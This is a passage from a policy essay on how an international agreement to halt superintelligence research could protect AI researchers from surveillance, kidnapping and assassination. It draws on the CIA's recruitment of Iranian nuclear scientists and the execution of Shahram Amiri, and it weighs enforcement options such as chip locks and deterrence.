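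The government would have to decide who qualified for protection. Its list would be shorter than an inspectors' register and more useful to an attacker, because it would name only the people the government considered most valuable or most at risk. Their travel plans would be even more dangerous, since an attacker could use them to find a person away from his guards. Frazier recognises that experts would have to trust the officials who held this information, and he wants the programme to be accountable and reasonably transparent.

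His proposal to subsidise companies' security avoids most of these problems. A company can put better locks and guards on a building where 1,000 people work without telling the government which of them matter. But building security does little to protect researchers at home, where Israel killed many of the Iranian scientists in 2025.

Guarding researchers can also hinder inspections. Iran's surviving nuclear scientists are harder to interview because they live in secure housing, and a government with a secret AI project could hide its staff in the same way. An agreement could require any country that guards its researchers to let inspectors meet them on request.

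### Researchers who move between countries

AI researchers often work abroad, and a researcher may live in one country, work for a company in another and use chips in a third. Scher and colleagues would hold all three countries responsible for stopping prohibited research, so that nobody could escape the rules by splitting the work between countries.

A researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement would be much harder to deal with. His old government would lose track of him, and other governments might suspect that he had left to continue banned work. Governments could pressure him to return or stop him from leaving. China already restricts some AI researchers' travel, and an agreement could give other governments an excuse to do the same. The draft forbids countries to restrict whistleblowers' movement, but it doesn't give other researchers a right to leave, even though a potential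 whistleblower usually needs to get out of the country before he can safely speak.

A less intrusive rule would require researchers to report a new job within a month of starting it, and would not require them to report trips in advance. Inspectors would sometimes learn of a move too late, but officials would have no list of researchers' upcoming trips, which is the information a kidnapper would most want.

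Countries could also compete for researchers who might otherwise move to a non-member. A 1992 US law made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for granting asylum.

### Paying researchers to stop

The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 to fund civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tracking researchers' jobs as well as paying them. It had a big advantage over a compulsory register, because scientists wanted to be on its lists and described their skills to improve their chances of getting a grant.

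Some evidence suggests that such payments work. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it. Saying you would consider a job is very different from taking it. At least one Soviet weapons expert did go to Iran, in 1996. Payments also depend on the host government's cooperation, and Russia withdrew from the centre in 2015.

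Paying off AI researchers would cost far more, because they are already well paid. Giving 5,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year. But many would not need a grant, because the draft agreement would still allow AI research on specific problems, such as medical diagnosis or new materials. The researchers most committed to building superintelligence might refuse any amount of money.

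The CIA relied on secret lists in its efforts to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. Former officials told the Los Angeles Times (*CIA has recruited Iranians to defect*, 2007) that the agency had chosen dozens of people by asking, "Who, if removed from the program, would have the biggest impact". Fewer than six well-placed Iranians had defected by then. None was essential to the programme, though one former official insisted that their departure had slowed it.

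An assassin would choose targets by the same criterion. Kevin Chalker, the former CIA officer who recruited Iranian scientists, told The New Yorker how the agency had presented its plan to officials who were considering commando raids. In his paraphrase, quoted in Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists*, the CIA would first learn what it could from the scientists, and "if they say no, then you can kill them." A more senior official confirmed the outline of his account. SpyTalk also reports that the CIA passed names to Israel, but that claim comes from a summary of another magazine's article and is hard to reconcile with Ronen Bergman's account, in which the CIA preferred not to know about the killings. If the claim is true, a list made for recruiting scientists was later used to choose whom to kill, and AI researchers would have good reason to fear that a list made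 for inspectors would be used the same way.

### The death of Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri was harmed by his own government, and a foreign one may have harmed him too. Born in 1977, he worked for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization and did nuclear research at Malek Ashtar University of Technology. In 2009 he disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. A year later he appeared in online videos filmed in the United States. In one he said American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, and in another he said he hoped to earn a doctorate in America and return to Iran if he could travel safely. He then walked into the office that represents Iran in Washington and demanded to go home.

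American officials said Amiri had come to the United States of his own free will and that the CIA had paid him $5 million for information, although he left without the money. Amiri said the CIA had offered him $50 million to stay. The Jordan Times' *Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery* (2016) reports that analysts suggested Iran had forced him back by threatening his family. His wife and son were still in Iran, but he denied that they had had any problems.

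Iranian officials welcomed the nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri home with flowers in July 2010. They later arrested him, tried him in secret and hanged him for spying in August 2016. His family had believed he was serving a ten-year sentence. His mother said he had not had a fair legal process, according to Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist*.

Iran hanged Amiri, who was a victim if the CIA had kidnapped him. If he instead defected willingly, the Americans treated him carelessly. In 2010 a US official publicly confirmed that Washington had received "useful information" from him, according to Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016). That was reckless, because he was within Iran's reach or soon would be.

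Iran hanged Amiri a year after it signed the JCPOA, which did not protect scientists accused of helping foreigners. An AI agreement could include an amnesty for researchers who had talked to foreign governments before it took effect. It could also give any researcher who went abroad the right to meet privately with a neutral official, who would ask whether he wanted to stay or go home. These measures might not have saved Amiri, but a private meeting might at least have shown whether he was a defector or a prisoner.

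### Does the threat have to reach individuals?

Supporters of tough enforcement argue that countries will break an agreement if violators face no serious consequences. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the NPT and kept developing nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. They consider deterrence essential to the agreement they propose. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could sabotage it with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop.

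Scher and colleagues are probably right that sanctions alone would not stop a determined government, but the threats they describe are against equipment. Their enforcement clause does not mention attacks on researchers. It permits the "physical disablement" of "assets directly enabling AI development", and its list of possible measures is not exhaustive, so a government could claim that an indispensable researcher was such an asset. They also cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, without mentioning the scientists whom Israel killed in the same war. Adding a sentence to the clause that rules out violence and threats against researchers would remove the doubt.

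Requiring an agreed body to approve attacks in advance would offer less protection than it seems. Under the draft, a country could attack first, and a council initially made up of the United States and China would review the attack afterwards. Since the council acts by consensus, either country could block a finding against itself. If the council had to approve attacks beforehand, the two could still agree to attack a third country, and the council's approval would not make their intelligence any better. It would be safer to let the council demand an interview or a prosecution, but not authorise a killing.

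Some enforcement would not require violence. Scher and colleagues describe locks that would disable chips unless several countries regularly approved their use, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres. A country that broke the agreement could lose its computing power this way.

These measures would not stop a small group that found a way to build superintelligence on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, killing five people to prevent it could seem a small harm by comparison. Many people would accept that argument if the danger were certain and there were no chance of arresting the group. But a project with five people and ordinary computers would also be the hardest kind to find, so a government could rarely be sure that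 it had identified the right people.

If another government was protecting the group, the attacker could threaten things that government valued, such as its other data centres or its trade, without needing a list of researchers.

A standing threat to kill researchers could also weaken deterrence by making violations harder to detect. To use invented numbers, suppose a cheating government would lose 100 if other countries discovered its project, and it puts the chance of discovery at 60%, for an expected loss of 60. Now suppose the other countries also threaten its researchers, which raises the possible loss to 120. If frightened researchers avoid inspectors and whistleblowers keep quiet, and the chance of discovery falls to 40%, the expected loss is only 48. With these losses, the harsher threat deters less whenever it pushes the chance of discovery below 50%.
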